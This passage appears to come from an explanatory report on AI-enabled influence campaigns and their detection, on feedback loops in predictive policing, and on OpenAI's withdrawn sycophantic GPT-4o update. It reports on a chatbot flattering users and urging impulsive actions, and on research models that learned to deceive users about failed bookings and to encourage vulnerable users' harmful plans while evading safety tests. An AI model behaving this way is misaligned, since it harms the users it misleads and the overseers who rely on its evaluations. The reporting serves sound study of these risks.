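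| 1 | One community on one platform | Posts from China against US data centres |
| 2 | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one | The Iranian comments |
| 3 | Several platforms, with some spread to real audiences | A supposed Israeli think tank promoted from Russia |
| 4 | News media outside social networks | The Iranian articles |
| 5 | Public figures take it up | The Russian campaign in Latin America |
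| 6 | A policy response or a call for violence | OpenAI has reported none |

Few campaigns that OpenAI has tracked rise above category 2. The Russian one was the first to reach category 5, because a political figure responded in public. The rating reflects how far the story travelled, but the operators were only partly responsible for its spread. Poles and Ukrainians already disagreed bitterly about Bandera, and OpenAI acknowledges that the fake drew on those tensions and added to them.

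The scale is useful because researchers can apply it quickly, using public evidence. Brookings' *Ben Nimmo on influence operations and the Breakout Scale* (2020) explains that they do not need to measure whether anyone's behaviour changed. A high rating is therefore not evidence of persuasion. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, accepts that AI can increase the quantity and quality of these campaigns, but treats their influence on public opinion as an open question. Readers of the Hoskins column, for example, may have already agreed with it or soon forgotten it.

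*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the scale works for campaigns that seek to go viral but has limits for those that don't need wide exposure. The impersonation of the Iranian activist would score very low, although deceiving a few of his contacts could seriously harm them.

### How a company catches a campaign

A company can begin an investigation after a tip from another company. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a case that started with a lead from WhatsApp. A company can also begin by noticing something odd in its own records. In August 2026, OpenAI exposed a campaign around the International Burke Institute, the supposed Israeli think tank in the table, after looking into some AI-generated social media posts (*Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026)).

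Investigators then look for connections between accounts and compare what users generated with what later appeared online. A request to polish an article about the Middle East seems innocent by itself, but suspicious when the same user writes prompts in Persian, hides their location, and asks for a biography of the supposed American author. The Russian operators made this work easier by having ChatGPT write reports for their bosses that included details of wages, hiring and firing. Linvill thinks this shortcut helped get them caught.

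The company then bans the accounts and may adjust its safeguards to catch similar activity. It passes information to other companies and the authorities, and may publish a report, which lets editors, platforms and other researchers look for traces the company can't see.

Each of these steps takes time, and a ban does not remove what a group has already published. The earliest Iranian article that OpenAI found dates from July 2025. In March 2026 Meta stopped an Iranian campaign that used "Michael Harrison", one of the seven invented names. Iran Journal reports that OpenAI had banned all the accounts by August, yet the latest article under one of the bylines appeared in October. An outlet may have republished an old piece, or the operators may have had drafts in reserve, switched to another tool or written without one.

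### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can check the public parts of these campaigns. OpenAI did not name the outlets that had published the Iranian articles, but journalists found several. NBC News counted at least 21 articles by four of the fake authors in Middle East Monitor, according to NPR. Location data on some of Hoskins's social media accounts pointed to Iran. In the August case, the Burke Institute's website listed at least three current or former Council on Foreign Relations experts, none of whom had heard of the institute (Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*).

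The private half is much harder to check because only OpenAI has the prompts, the account records and the reasoning that linked one account to another. OpenAI found that the operators exaggerated their successes and claimed credit for events they had not caused, so their own reports are unreliable too. OpenAI did not say which organisation was behind either campaign. It noted signs of a link between the Russian operators and Politology, a successor to the influence network of the late Yevgeny Prigozhin, but could not establish that Politology ran the campaign.

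Outside researchers have corrected OpenAI once. In 2024 it put a Russian campaign called Stop News in category 3, largely because British websites seemed to have formed partnerships with it. The French agency VIGINUM and other researchers then showed that the partnerships were probably fictional and that the operators had exploited technical flaws to add their material to those sites. OpenAI lowered the rating to category 2 in *Operation “Stop News”* (2025). The researchers could find this error because the evidence was on public websites, but nobody outside the company could have corrected a mistake about which accounts belonged to the group.

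Threat reports also can't show how common such misuse is. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes its cases as the most notable and novel ones, not typical misuse. A company publishes only the campaigns it caught and chose to describe, so a rise in the number of reports could mean more misuse, better detection or a larger team. Estimating the total would require a broad sample of conversations, as in providers' usage analysis, but even then a well-disguised campaign might look like ordinary editing work.

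### Do bans only move the problem elsewhere?

There is good evidence that some banned groups come back. OpenAI first disrupted the Stop News operation in 2024, and by 2025 it was banning more accounts that seemed to be continuing the same work. The operators now used ChatGPT to generate far fewer images and more text, including scripts for news-style videos that they made with other companies' tools. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes switching between models as a wider pattern, and cites a campaign that Anthropic had already exposed.

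Some groups that lose access to one AI service may already subscribe to another. Lautman reports that researchers at INPACT found invoices showing that Politology had paid for both ChatGPT and Claude. A group with two subscriptions can lose one and immediately continue with the other. It could also run an open-weight model on its own computers, where the developer can't monitor its use. Translating and polishing articles doesn't require the most capable model, so this kind of misuse is easier to move to another model than, for example, a sophisticated cyberattack.

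But groups don't always use the alternatives they have. The operators of the Chinese data-centre campaign used American models instead of Chinese ones, and OpenAI did not know why (PC Gamer's *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation that used ChatGPT*). The Russian and Iranian groups used VPNs, which disguise a user's location, to reach ChatGPT. Until they are caught, such groups may care more about convenience or quality than secrecy.

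Defenders of bans say that bans make influence campaigns harder to run. This is probably true, since a banned group has to open new accounts, learn new tools and redo some work, but nobody seems to have measured how much harder. The poor results of Stop News after its return, when its main account on X had only 172 followers, are weak evidence that the ban worked, because OpenAI's corrected rating suggests that it had not reached many real readers before the ban either.

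The argument that enforcement reveals networks is much stronger. People promoting the Burke Institute used ChatGPT only for social media posts and replies, logos and summaries, but those led OpenAI to the institute's website. OpenAI sampled 36 articles there and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. Editors learned about the seven fake journalists because OpenAI had investigated the accounts and published the names. If it had banned the accounts silently, the articles' readers and publishers would not have found out.

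Bans do little to stop influence campaigns, and much of the value of enforcement comes from investigating the campaigns and publishing the findings. That value is easily lost, because it depends on groups continuing to use services whose owners can see their activity, and each report shows other groups which habits to avoid. If campaigns move to open-weight models, AI companies will no longer be able to see what they do, even if the campaigns become no more effective.

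Publishers have defences that don't depend on which model a group uses. PeaceVoice tightened its rules on AI-generated submissions after learning of the deception. That may discourage some fakes, but the rules target AI-generated text rather than invented authors, who can also submit articles written by humans. A better check would be to confirm that a new contributor exists, for example by video call and with a reference from someone the editor already knows. This would also inconvenience honest freelancers, and a group could still pay a real person to lend their name.

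### Text planted for chatbots

The Pravda network is a large collection of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in many languages. Critics accuse it of publishing more for chatbots than for human readers, so that chatbots will repeat its claims. The material could reach a chatbot through its training data or a web search. The search route is easier to block, since the provider can exclude known sites without training a new model.

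In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims about a third of the time. NewsGuard put each of 15 claims to the chatbots in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from someone trying to spread it.

Later that year, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues published *LLMs grooming or data voids?* in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review. They tested four chatbots and found that only about 5% of answers repeated disinformation and about 8% cited sites in the Pravda network. They attributed most of the citations to "data voids", subjects with few reliable sources, and found little evidence that Russia had manipulated the chatbots.

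The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the mix of prompts can greatly change the rate. If, to use invented numbers, a chatbot repeats a false claim in 5% of its answers to neutral questions, 25% of its answers to leading questions, and 70% of its answers to people who ask for propaganda, it would score 33% on an equal mix of the three and 5% on neutral questions alone. The lower figure is a better guide to what an ordinary user will see. The higher one is more useful for judging whether the chatbot would help someone who already wants to spread the claim, which is a different problem and can occur without any planted text.

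A network that wanted chatbots to repeat its claims would do well to write about subjects that nobody else covers. A false story about a famous event competes with thousands of accurate reports, whereas one about an obscure subject may have no competition. Data voids and deliberate manipulation can therefore both help explain why a chatbot repeats a false claim.

Both tests describe the chatbots of 2025, and others have since tried the same approach. *Fake Think Tanks, AI Influence Campaigns, and the Outbreak Nobody Is Watching* (Orr Bueno, 2026) describes the Hanover Institute for Public Policy, a fake American think tank. A marketing firm with the Israeli government as its client created the institute, which put out over 100 unsigned reports in little more than a week, apparently to influence search engines and AI assistants. The volume is evidence of intent, but it doesn't show whether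 the campaign succeeded. To measure that, researchers would have to ask chatbots the same ordinary questions before and after such pages appear and compare the answers.

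## Predictive policing: when a system's outputs become its data

The Pravda network's operators appear to be trying to change what chatbots repeat, but a system can also distort its own data without anyone intending it. Researchers have explained this most fully for software that forecasts crime. Police record some crimes only because an officer was there to see them. If forecasts based on those records determine where officers go next, the forecasts help create the data for later ones.

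PredPol was the best-known program of this kind in the United States. Professors at the University of California, Los Angeles, developed it, and it came out in 2011. It forecast places, not people. For each shift it marked boxes of 500 by 500 feet on a map, and officers were supposed to patrol them when they had time. The Markup (2021), a news outlet that investigates technology, reports that the algorithm derived from one for predicting earthquake aftershocks. Its only inputs were the type, place and time of past crimes. Each box had a background crime rate, and every recorded crime raised the forecast for a while:

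predicted rate = μ + the sum, over past crimes in the box, of kω × e^(−ω × time since the crime)

Here μ is the background rate, k is the average number of further crimes that follow from each crime, and ω is how quickly the effect fades. The formula treats a burglary that a resident phoned in the same as a drug deal that an officer saw while patrolling a marked box. Researchers call the first a reported crime and the second a discovered crime. The difference matters because discovered crimes depend directly on where the police go.

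### Oakland's drug records

Police records are hard to check against actual crime because nobody has a full list of the crimes that police missed. Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, addressed this by studying drug use, which the US government also measures by survey. They combined the survey with a simulated population that matched the make-up of Oakland, California, to estimate how many drug users lived in each part of the city. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly, but two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as areas outside them.

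Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on Oakland's drug records for every day of 2011. Black residents would have experienced targeted patrols at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was about the same in both groups. The algorithm copied a pattern already in the records, so this result doesn't involve a feedback loop.

To study the loop, the researchers assumed that sending a patrol to an area would increase the number of crimes observed there by 20%. They fed the larger number into the next day's forecast. The gap between the predicted crime rate in the targeted areas and the rate elsewhere kept growing.

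The 20% was an assumption, so the simulation shows the direction of the effect but not its size. The simulated patrols also found crime but never deterred it. Critics also objected that people don't always use drugs at home and that PredPol did not forecast drug crime. *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, which Lum wrote for the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, replies that about 65% of the incidents were for possession and that most drug use happens indoors. It adds, correctly, that the loop would appear even if the estimates of drug use were wrong. The second objection still has some merit. Police find many drug offences by looking for them, but they usually hear about a burglary from the victim, so a loop should be weaker for the crimes that PredPol did forecast.

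### Two districts and an urn

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) explained the loop with a much simpler model. One officer covers two districts, A and B. An urn contains one ball for each recorded crime, coloured by district. Every morning the officer draws a ball at random, puts it back and patrols the matching district. If the officer finds a crime there, they add another ball of that colour to the urn.

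Suppose the officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. If patrols matched crime, B would get 11 out of every 21, or 52.4%. Now start with one ball for each district, and suppose that the first two crimes turn up in B and the third in A:

| Crimes found so far | Balls for A | Balls for B | Chance of patrolling B | Chance that the next crime found is in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
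| None | 1 | 1 | 50.0% | 52.4% |
| One in B | 1 | 2 | 66.7% | 68.8% |
| Two in B | 1 | 3 | 75.0% | 76.7% |
| Two in B, one in A | 2 | 3 | 60.0% | 62.3% |

The last column comes from multiplying the number of balls for each district by its crime rate. With one ball for A and three for B, the weights are 1 × 10 = 10 and 3 × 11 = 33, so the next crime found is in B with probability 33/43, or 76.7%.

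The last column is always a little higher than the one before it. Whatever the urn contains, new records favour B slightly more than the old ones did, so B's share tends to grow. If B's share of the balls is x, its share of new balls is 11x / (11x + 10(1 − x)). B's share can settle only where the two are equal, at x = 0 or x = 1, and it can't settle at 0 because even a small share tends to grow. In the long run the officer therefore goes to B every day, although B has only a tenth more crime than A.

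If the two crime rates were exactly equal, B's share of patrols would have no tendency to rise or fall, and early luck would decide where it settled. Starting from one ball each, the share would be equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 100%.

This can take a very long time, however. If each area started with ten balls and luck favored neither, B would reach two-thirds of patrols only after the officer had found about 30,000 crimes, which would take nearly 800 years. Over any realistic period, the starting records and early luck would matter more than the small difference in crime. The process is faster when crime rates differ more or when old records expire. Ensign and colleagues simulated two Oakland areas with an estimated 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day, and removed 1% of the balls after each round. Within 1,000 days, the simulations converged on sending every patrol to the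 area with more incidents, which should have received 56.7% of patrols based on its share of incidents.

Crimes that residents report weaken the loop, because reports come in from both districts wherever the officer is. If reports match the true crime rates and count as much as discoveries, the formula that Ensign and colleagues derive gives B 53.6% of patrols in the long run, close to the correct 52.4%. The busier Oakland area gets about 60% instead of 57%. Ensign and colleagues stress that reports never remove the error completely, and when they simulated PredPol itself, it still seemed prone to runaway feedback with many reports included. But in the urn model, at least, severe runaway feedback occurs only for crimes that police mostly discover themselves.

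Their correction discounts crimes found where police already spend most of their time. After finding a crime, the officer draws a second ball and records the crime only if that ball is for the other district. Suppose 75% of patrols go to B. Over 8,000 days, the officer finds 660 crimes in 6,000 days in B and 200 crimes in 2,000 days in A. The officer records a quarter of B's crimes (165) and three-quarters of A's (150), a ratio of 11 to 10. This matches the ratio of the true crime rates, so the urn moves back towards the correct split.

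A police department could do this without seeing the software's code, by filtering the records before entering them. But it would need to know where its officers actually went, and few departments have shared such data with outsiders. The correction also assumes that officers are equally likely to notice a crime in either district. If they search people more readily in B, the extra arrests will still look like more crime.

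### When retraining settles

The same problem arises wherever people act on a prediction. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible, because a published forecast would change the economy it described. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) recounts how three economists answered him in 1954. They showed that if the outcome responds to the forecast without sudden jumps, at least one forecast will still come true after it is published.

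*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) extended this idea to machine learning, where developers usually respond to changing data by retraining the model. One of its examples is a bank that charges risky borrowers more interest, which makes them more likely to default.

An example with invented numbers shows the effect of retraining in such a case. Two groups of borrowers would default at rates of 60% and 40% if the bank charged everyone the same. For every point by which the bank's prediction differs from 50%, the group's actual default rate moves another fifth of a point in the same direction. The bank predicts 60% for the first group and charges it more, and 62% default. After retraining, the bank predicts 62%, and 62.4% default. With further retraining, the prediction settles at 62.5%, which leads to an actual default rate of 62.5%.

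This model is stable, meaning that it has the lowest error on the data that result from using it, so retraining gives the same model again. An optimal model has the lowest error when the bank tests each model on the data that model would itself produce. Here the optimal model predicts that 66.7% of the riskier group will default, and 63.3% do. This overestimate pushes the two groups further apart, which makes defaults easier to predict, so the average squared error is slightly lower than the stable model's (0.2333 against 0.2344). The model is optimal only in terms of the bank's prediction error, and the riskier borrowers are worse off than under the stable model.

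In symbols, θ (theta) stands for the model's parameters and D(θ) for the data that appear when that model is in use:

- θ is stable if no other model has a lower average loss on D(θ).
- θ is optimal if no other model θ′ has a lower average loss on its own data, D(θ′).

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining settles on a single stable model if

ε < γ / β

- ε (epsilon) is how strongly the world reacts to the model. It is the most that the data can shift for each unit of change in the model's parameters.
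- β (beta) is how strongly training reacts to the data. It limits how much a shift in the data can change the slope of the loss, which determines the direction in which training moves the model.
- γ (gamma) is how sharply the loss curves upwards on either side of the best model. When the curve is steep, new data move the best model only a little.

Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If εβ/γ is 1/2, five rounds reduce the distance to at most 1/32 of its original size. If it is 1 or more, retraining may never settle. For example, suppose a navigation app predicts that a back road will be clear, so drivers fill it. The developer retrains the app, which now predicts a jam, so drivers stay away and the road is clear again. The predictions could alternate indefinitely.

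### Stable but wrong

A stable model can still perform badly. Perdomo and colleagues showed that the stable and optimal models are close together when the model has little effect on the data. When the effect is larger, the stable model can be the worst one available, as Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) proved with a short example in *Outside the Echo Chamber*.

In a numerical example, the model is a single number θ between −1 and 1, the data it produces always equal 0.75θ, and the loss is θ²/2 − θ × data. Here ε is 0.75 and γ/β is 1, so retraining is certain to settle. It starts at θ = 1, where the loss is −0.25, the lowest any model can achieve. The best response to the resulting data is θ = 0.75, then 0.56, then 0.42, and so on towards 0. Although each new θ minimizes the loss on the latest data, the loss on the data it then produces rises from −0.25 to −0.14, −0.08 and −0.04, and eventually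 to 0, the highest possible.

Miller and colleagues compare stable models to echo chambers because the data a stable model produces give its developer no reason to change it. The officer with the urn ends up in the same position. When every patrol goes to district B, officers discover crime only there, and the records never show that A has almost as much. A police department therefore can't take steady forecasts as a sign that its system works.

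The original theory assumes that a given model always produces the same data, whatever came before it. The urn doesn't fit this assumption, because its past records affect where the officer goes, and neither does a real city. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, review later versions that include such a memory. Others have adapted the theory to modern practice:

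- *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) makes the data depend on the model's predictions instead of its parameters, since two neural networks can have very different parameters and still predict the same things.
- Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, retrain on data from earlier rounds as well as the latest one, and show that this settles in more cases and can settle faster.
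- Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, study what a developer can learn about future users from existing ones when both groups react to the predictions. In the worst case, existing users make the predictions come true while the wider population does the opposite, so the model looks better than it is.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that a company can reduce its prediction errors either by learning what people are like or by steering them towards more predictable behaviour. A video service can do either, and so can the developer of a chatbot trained on users' ratings.

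### What happened when police used it

The main field evidence comes from a trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers received a map with 20 boxes to patrol, chosen by either the algorithm or a human crime analyst. The choice between the two was random, and officers were not told which had picked the boxes. *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) is the original paper on the trial.

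*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) later compared arrests on algorithm days and analyst days. It found no significant difference in the racial make-up of the people arrested, either across the divisions or inside the boxes. Total arrests in each division were unchanged or slightly lower on algorithm days.

Arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled on algorithm days, which Brantingham and colleagues attribute to the algorithm choosing boxes with more crime. Arrests per recorded crime were about the same in two divisions and fell from 14.9% to 8.5% in the third. Dividing by recorded crime is reasonable if residents reported nearly all the crimes. If officers discovered some of them, it could hide the effect of extra patrols, which would raise both arrests and recorded crime.

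The trial is good evidence that switching from analysts to this algorithm did not quickly change who was arrested. It can't show whether arrests were already biased, as Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge, because both sets of maps could have had the same bias. It also could not have detected a runaway loop. The two kinds of map alternated within the same divisions, so any crime that officers discovered on an algorithm day could enter the records used to make both. And the forecasts covered burglary, car theft and theft from cars, which victims usually report.

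Patrols can also prevent crime, which weakens the feedback loop. If fewer crimes occur in a marked box, fewer enter the records, and the forecast for that box falls. In the Los Angeles trial, crime fell by an average of 7.4% with the algorithm's maps and 3.5% with the analysts', although the uncertainty was too large to establish that the algorithm did better. *Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) also found that patrols in predicted boxes reduced serious property crime in another large US jurisdiction. Whether a real system enters a runaway loop therefore depends partly on whether patrols uncover more crime than they prevent. That balance probably differs between drug dealing and car theft.

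The Markup obtained 5.9 million PredPol predictions for 38 US cities and counties from an unsecured server and analysed where they fell. The most heavily targeted neighbourhoods had larger shares of Black and Latino residents than their jurisdictions as a whole, and most also had more low-income households. This doesn't contradict the Los Angeles trial, which examined whom officers arrested rather than where the algorithm placed its boxes. In the 11 places that supplied arrest data, arrest rates in the marked areas were the same whether or not PredPol had predicted a crime that day. The Markup had almost no data on whether officers followed the predictions.

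PredPol's founders knew about the uneven targeting. A study led by one of them estimated that in Indianapolis the algorithm would have given Latino residents two to four times as much patrol as white residents. The researchers found an adjustment that reduced the gap but made the forecasts less accurate. The company did not adopt it, and its chief executive argued that the change would reduce protection for the neighbourhoods with the most victims. That argument is serious if the records reflect where people are victimised, but whether they do is disputed.

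### How accurate were the forecasts?

*Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (The Markup, 2023) compares 23,631 predictions from 2018 for Plainfield, New Jersey, with crimes reported to the police. Fewer than 100 predictions, under half a percent, matched a crime of the right type at the right place and time. Only Plainfield gave The Markup enough patrol data to test the predictions' accuracy.

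That figure makes the software look even worse than it was, because the software produced 80 predictions a day for a town that recorded only about one relevant crime a day. Even if it had predicted every crime, with one prediction for each, only about 1.4% of its predictions would have come true. A fairer measure is the share of crimes it predicted. The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) puts this at 34 out of 336, or 10%, which it describes as slightly better than throwing darts at a map. That is still a poor result for a tool that cost Plainfield $20,500 in the first year.

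Plainfield's officers hardly used the software. They visited 129 of the 23,760 locations it marked, and officials said that even those visits were coincidences. The Plainfield case is therefore evidence about the software's accuracy but not about feedback, because the forecasts did not affect the patrols.

A runaway loop could make forecasts look more accurate, since officers would keep finding crime where the software sent them. The Markup avoided this problem by leaving out boxes that officers had visited. A department that counted successful predictions without doing so might mistake a growing loop for an improving system. To detect a loop, it would have to send some patrols to randomly chosen places and compare what they found, or follow the records over several years alongside a survey of victims. None of these field studies did either, so the runaway loop is well established in theory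 and simulation but not yet in a working police department.

### Why cities gave it up

Doubts about whether the software worked seem to have mattered at least as much as worries about feedback loops. According to *What Works in American Policing, Part 6*, a July 2026 review by the R Street Institute, a US think tank, the Los Angeles police department's inspector general found too little data to show that PredPol reduced crime. The department dropped it in 2020. Plainfield let its contract end, and Elgin, Illinois, also stopped using the software, after its officers found that the predictions resembled their own.

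Predictive policing faced public pressure as well as these audits. Activists had long argued that the software would send police back to the neighbourhoods they already patrolled most, and basic facts about the Los Angeles programmes came out only after years of litigation over public records. In 2020 Santa Cruz, California, where PredPol was founded, became the first US city to ban predictive policing.

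PredPol changed its name to Geolitica in 2021 and closed at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, the company behind the ShotSpotter gunshot detectors, hired its engineers and moved its customers to SoundThinking's own patrol-management product. SoundThinking said it had not bought Geolitica's crime-prediction code, but it had acquired HunchLab, a rival forecasting program, in 2018. Cities that lost PredPol therefore did not necessarily stop using software to direct patrols.

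In 2026 few police departments buy crime forecasting as a separate product. R Street Institute reports that forecasting has become one function of larger systems that combine many kinds of data, which makes it harder for outsiders to study. Research on whether it works remains limited. A 2024 review of place-based prediction screened 161 studies and found only six that met the strongest standard of evidence.

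Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned systems that forecast criminal behaviour by profiling individuals. The ban doesn't seem to cover forecasts about places, such as PredPol's, but the Act has a separate rule on feedback loops in some systems that keep learning after release.

US law enforcement agencies have continued to make forecasts about individual people despite some notable failures. Chicago ended its list of people at risk of involvement in shootings in 2019, after its inspector general criticised the scores as unreliable. A Florida sheriff's office agreed in 2024 to end a programme that had sent deputies repeatedly to visit people flagged by an algorithm, including children. Techdirt reported in September 2026, based on an investigation by 404 Media, that US Border Patrol units analyse Americans' financial activity and other data to choose drivers for local police to stop.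 If the results of those stops inform later choices, the problem in the urn model could recur with drivers instead of districts, because the police would learn little about the drivers they never stop.

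## ChatGPT's flattering update and the users who wanted the model back

When a police department uses forecasts to direct its patrols, those forecasts help shape its crime records. Something similar can happen when a company trains a chatbot on users' ratings, because users rate answers that earlier training has shaped. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered people. The company then explained in some detail how users' ratings had contributed to the flattery, so outsiders can follow at least part of this feedback loop.

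The update had made the model more sycophantic, meaning more prone to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Some sycophancy is trivial, such as praise for a dull poem. But according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

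### From thumbs-up to new model

To update a model, OpenAI first trains it on examples of ideal answers and then uses reinforcement learning. The model answers a prompt, OpenAI scores the answer with several reward signals, and training makes higher-scoring answers more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful, and whether users like it. The model's behaviour depends on how much weight each signal gets.

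In the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This was reasonable to try, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes favour answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users rate them 0.5 and 0.9.

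| Weight on users' ratings | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 |

The primary signal is the same in both rows, but the flattering answer scores higher in the second because the ratings have more weight. This happens once their weight passes one-third. Near that point, a small change in the weights can have a large effect on the model, because it can change whether training makes candid or flattering answers more common. OpenAI did not give its real weights.

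OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment". The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI thinks each may have contributed to the problem when they were combined. Memory seemed to make sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly. OpenAI did not report training the same model with and without the ratings, the comparison needed to isolate their effect, so the evidence does not establish that the thumbs-up button caused the flattery.

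The episode also shows only one round of the feedback loop. Ratings helped change the model, people used the changed model, and OpenAI withdrew the update before training again on their ratings. Another round would probably have pushed the model further in the same direction, because the people who tested it liked it.

### How the update passed its checks

OpenAI tested the update in four main ways before releasing it. One was offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared questions about subjects such as maths and coding. The results generally looked good, including on tests of behaviour. But none of the tests that OpenAI used to approve releases specifically tracked sycophancy, although the company's published rules for its models discouraged it and staff had discussed the risk for some time. Researchers were already working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work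 was not yet part of the release process.

Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they focused on harm that a malicious user might do with the model, and also covered high-stakes questions about subjects such as suicide and health. They could miss a chatbot encouraging an angry user to quit a job, because that user isn't malicious and the conversation may not touch on any subject the tests cover.

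Expert testers came closest to catching the problem. After spending time talking to the model, some reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. But nobody had explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style.

Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. The results suggested that people liked the update. OpenAI weighed these results against the testers' unease and decided to launch, which it later called the wrong decision.

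The A/B test was a poor way to settle that disagreement, because it relied partly on the same ratings that OpenAI had just added to training. If a model trained to win approval then wins more of it, the training has worked, but the answers may not be any better. The only evidence of a problem was the testers' vague complaint, which didn't depend on users' approval.

In fairness to OpenAI, a company would release very little if it let every vague complaint block a launch. A specific test for sycophancy would have let the testers check their suspicion.

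### The rollback and OpenAI's promises

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, the company had concluded from early usage and user feedback that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's hidden instructions to reduce the problem quickly. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI could roll the update back quickly and completely because it controls the computers ChatGPT runs on and had an earlier version to restore. Tesla, by contrast, had to write new safeguards for its recall and hope that drivers would respond to them. The rollback could not, however, undo anything people had already done on the model's advice.

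OpenAI's first statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. The company promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to let users choose among several default personalities. In its fuller account of 2 May, it also promised to:

- treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the A/B test looks good
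- add tests for sycophancy to the release process
- let volunteers try some updates before release
- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations

The first of these matters most, because following it in April could have stopped the launch. It is also hard for outsiders to check, since the public doesn't normally hear about updates a company decides not to release. The promise of more personalities may undermine the others, because some users will choose the most flattering one.

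### What training on approval can do

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had already studied a more extreme version of this loop in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. In each round, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, talked to users simulated by other language models, and the researchers trained it on the users' positive and negative ratings.

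In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and rated it highly if it supported them. The model at first gave mostly sensible advice, but within a few rounds it was encouraging them. In another, users asked for help with a booking, and the booking tool returned an error they couldn't see. The model learned to tell them the booking had succeeded.

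Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the therapy chatbot's users exploitable in this way. The model learned to recognise those users from background information and encouraged their harmful plans, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. Average ratings would probably not reveal such a problem. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, so 2% would have been 10 million people.

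The safeguards the researchers tried were only partly effective. Adding ordinary safety training data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the data, but it improved the model's scores on safety benchmarks. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking setting, though, the chatbot then stopped lying to people and learned to talk them out of booking, a tactic that is harder to detect. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little change even in the most harmful models.

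These experiments are now dated, and they involved no real users. The researchers designed the ratings to be exploitable, and they describe one of their settings as unrealistic. They got similar results with larger models, up to 27 billion parameters, but those are also small by current standards. In OpenAI's update, users' ratings were only one signal among several. The experiments are good evidence that training on approval can produce manipulation, but they don't show how often this happens in commercial products. They also suggest OpenAI was lucky that its update flattered people widely enough for the problem to become obvious in a weekend. Flattery aimed at a vulnerable minority could have lasted much longer.

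### How flattering answers affect people

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), published in Science in March 2026, reports a set of experiments with people. The researchers first tested 11 models on requests for advice and found that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them 51% of the time on average.

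Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) say in a preprint of the same title that they tested a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, which predates the update that OpenAI withdrew. Sycophancy was therefore already common in models from OpenAI and other companies, and the rollback did not remove it.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either supported or criticised what they had done. In the third, participants discussed a dispute from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o, over eight exchanges. The researchers had told the model to treat the user's actions as either justified or unjustified. The table shows how people who got supportive replies differed from those who got critical ones.

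| | Imagined dispute, first experiment | Imagined dispute, second experiment | Own dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Belief that they were right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −28% | −21% | −10% |

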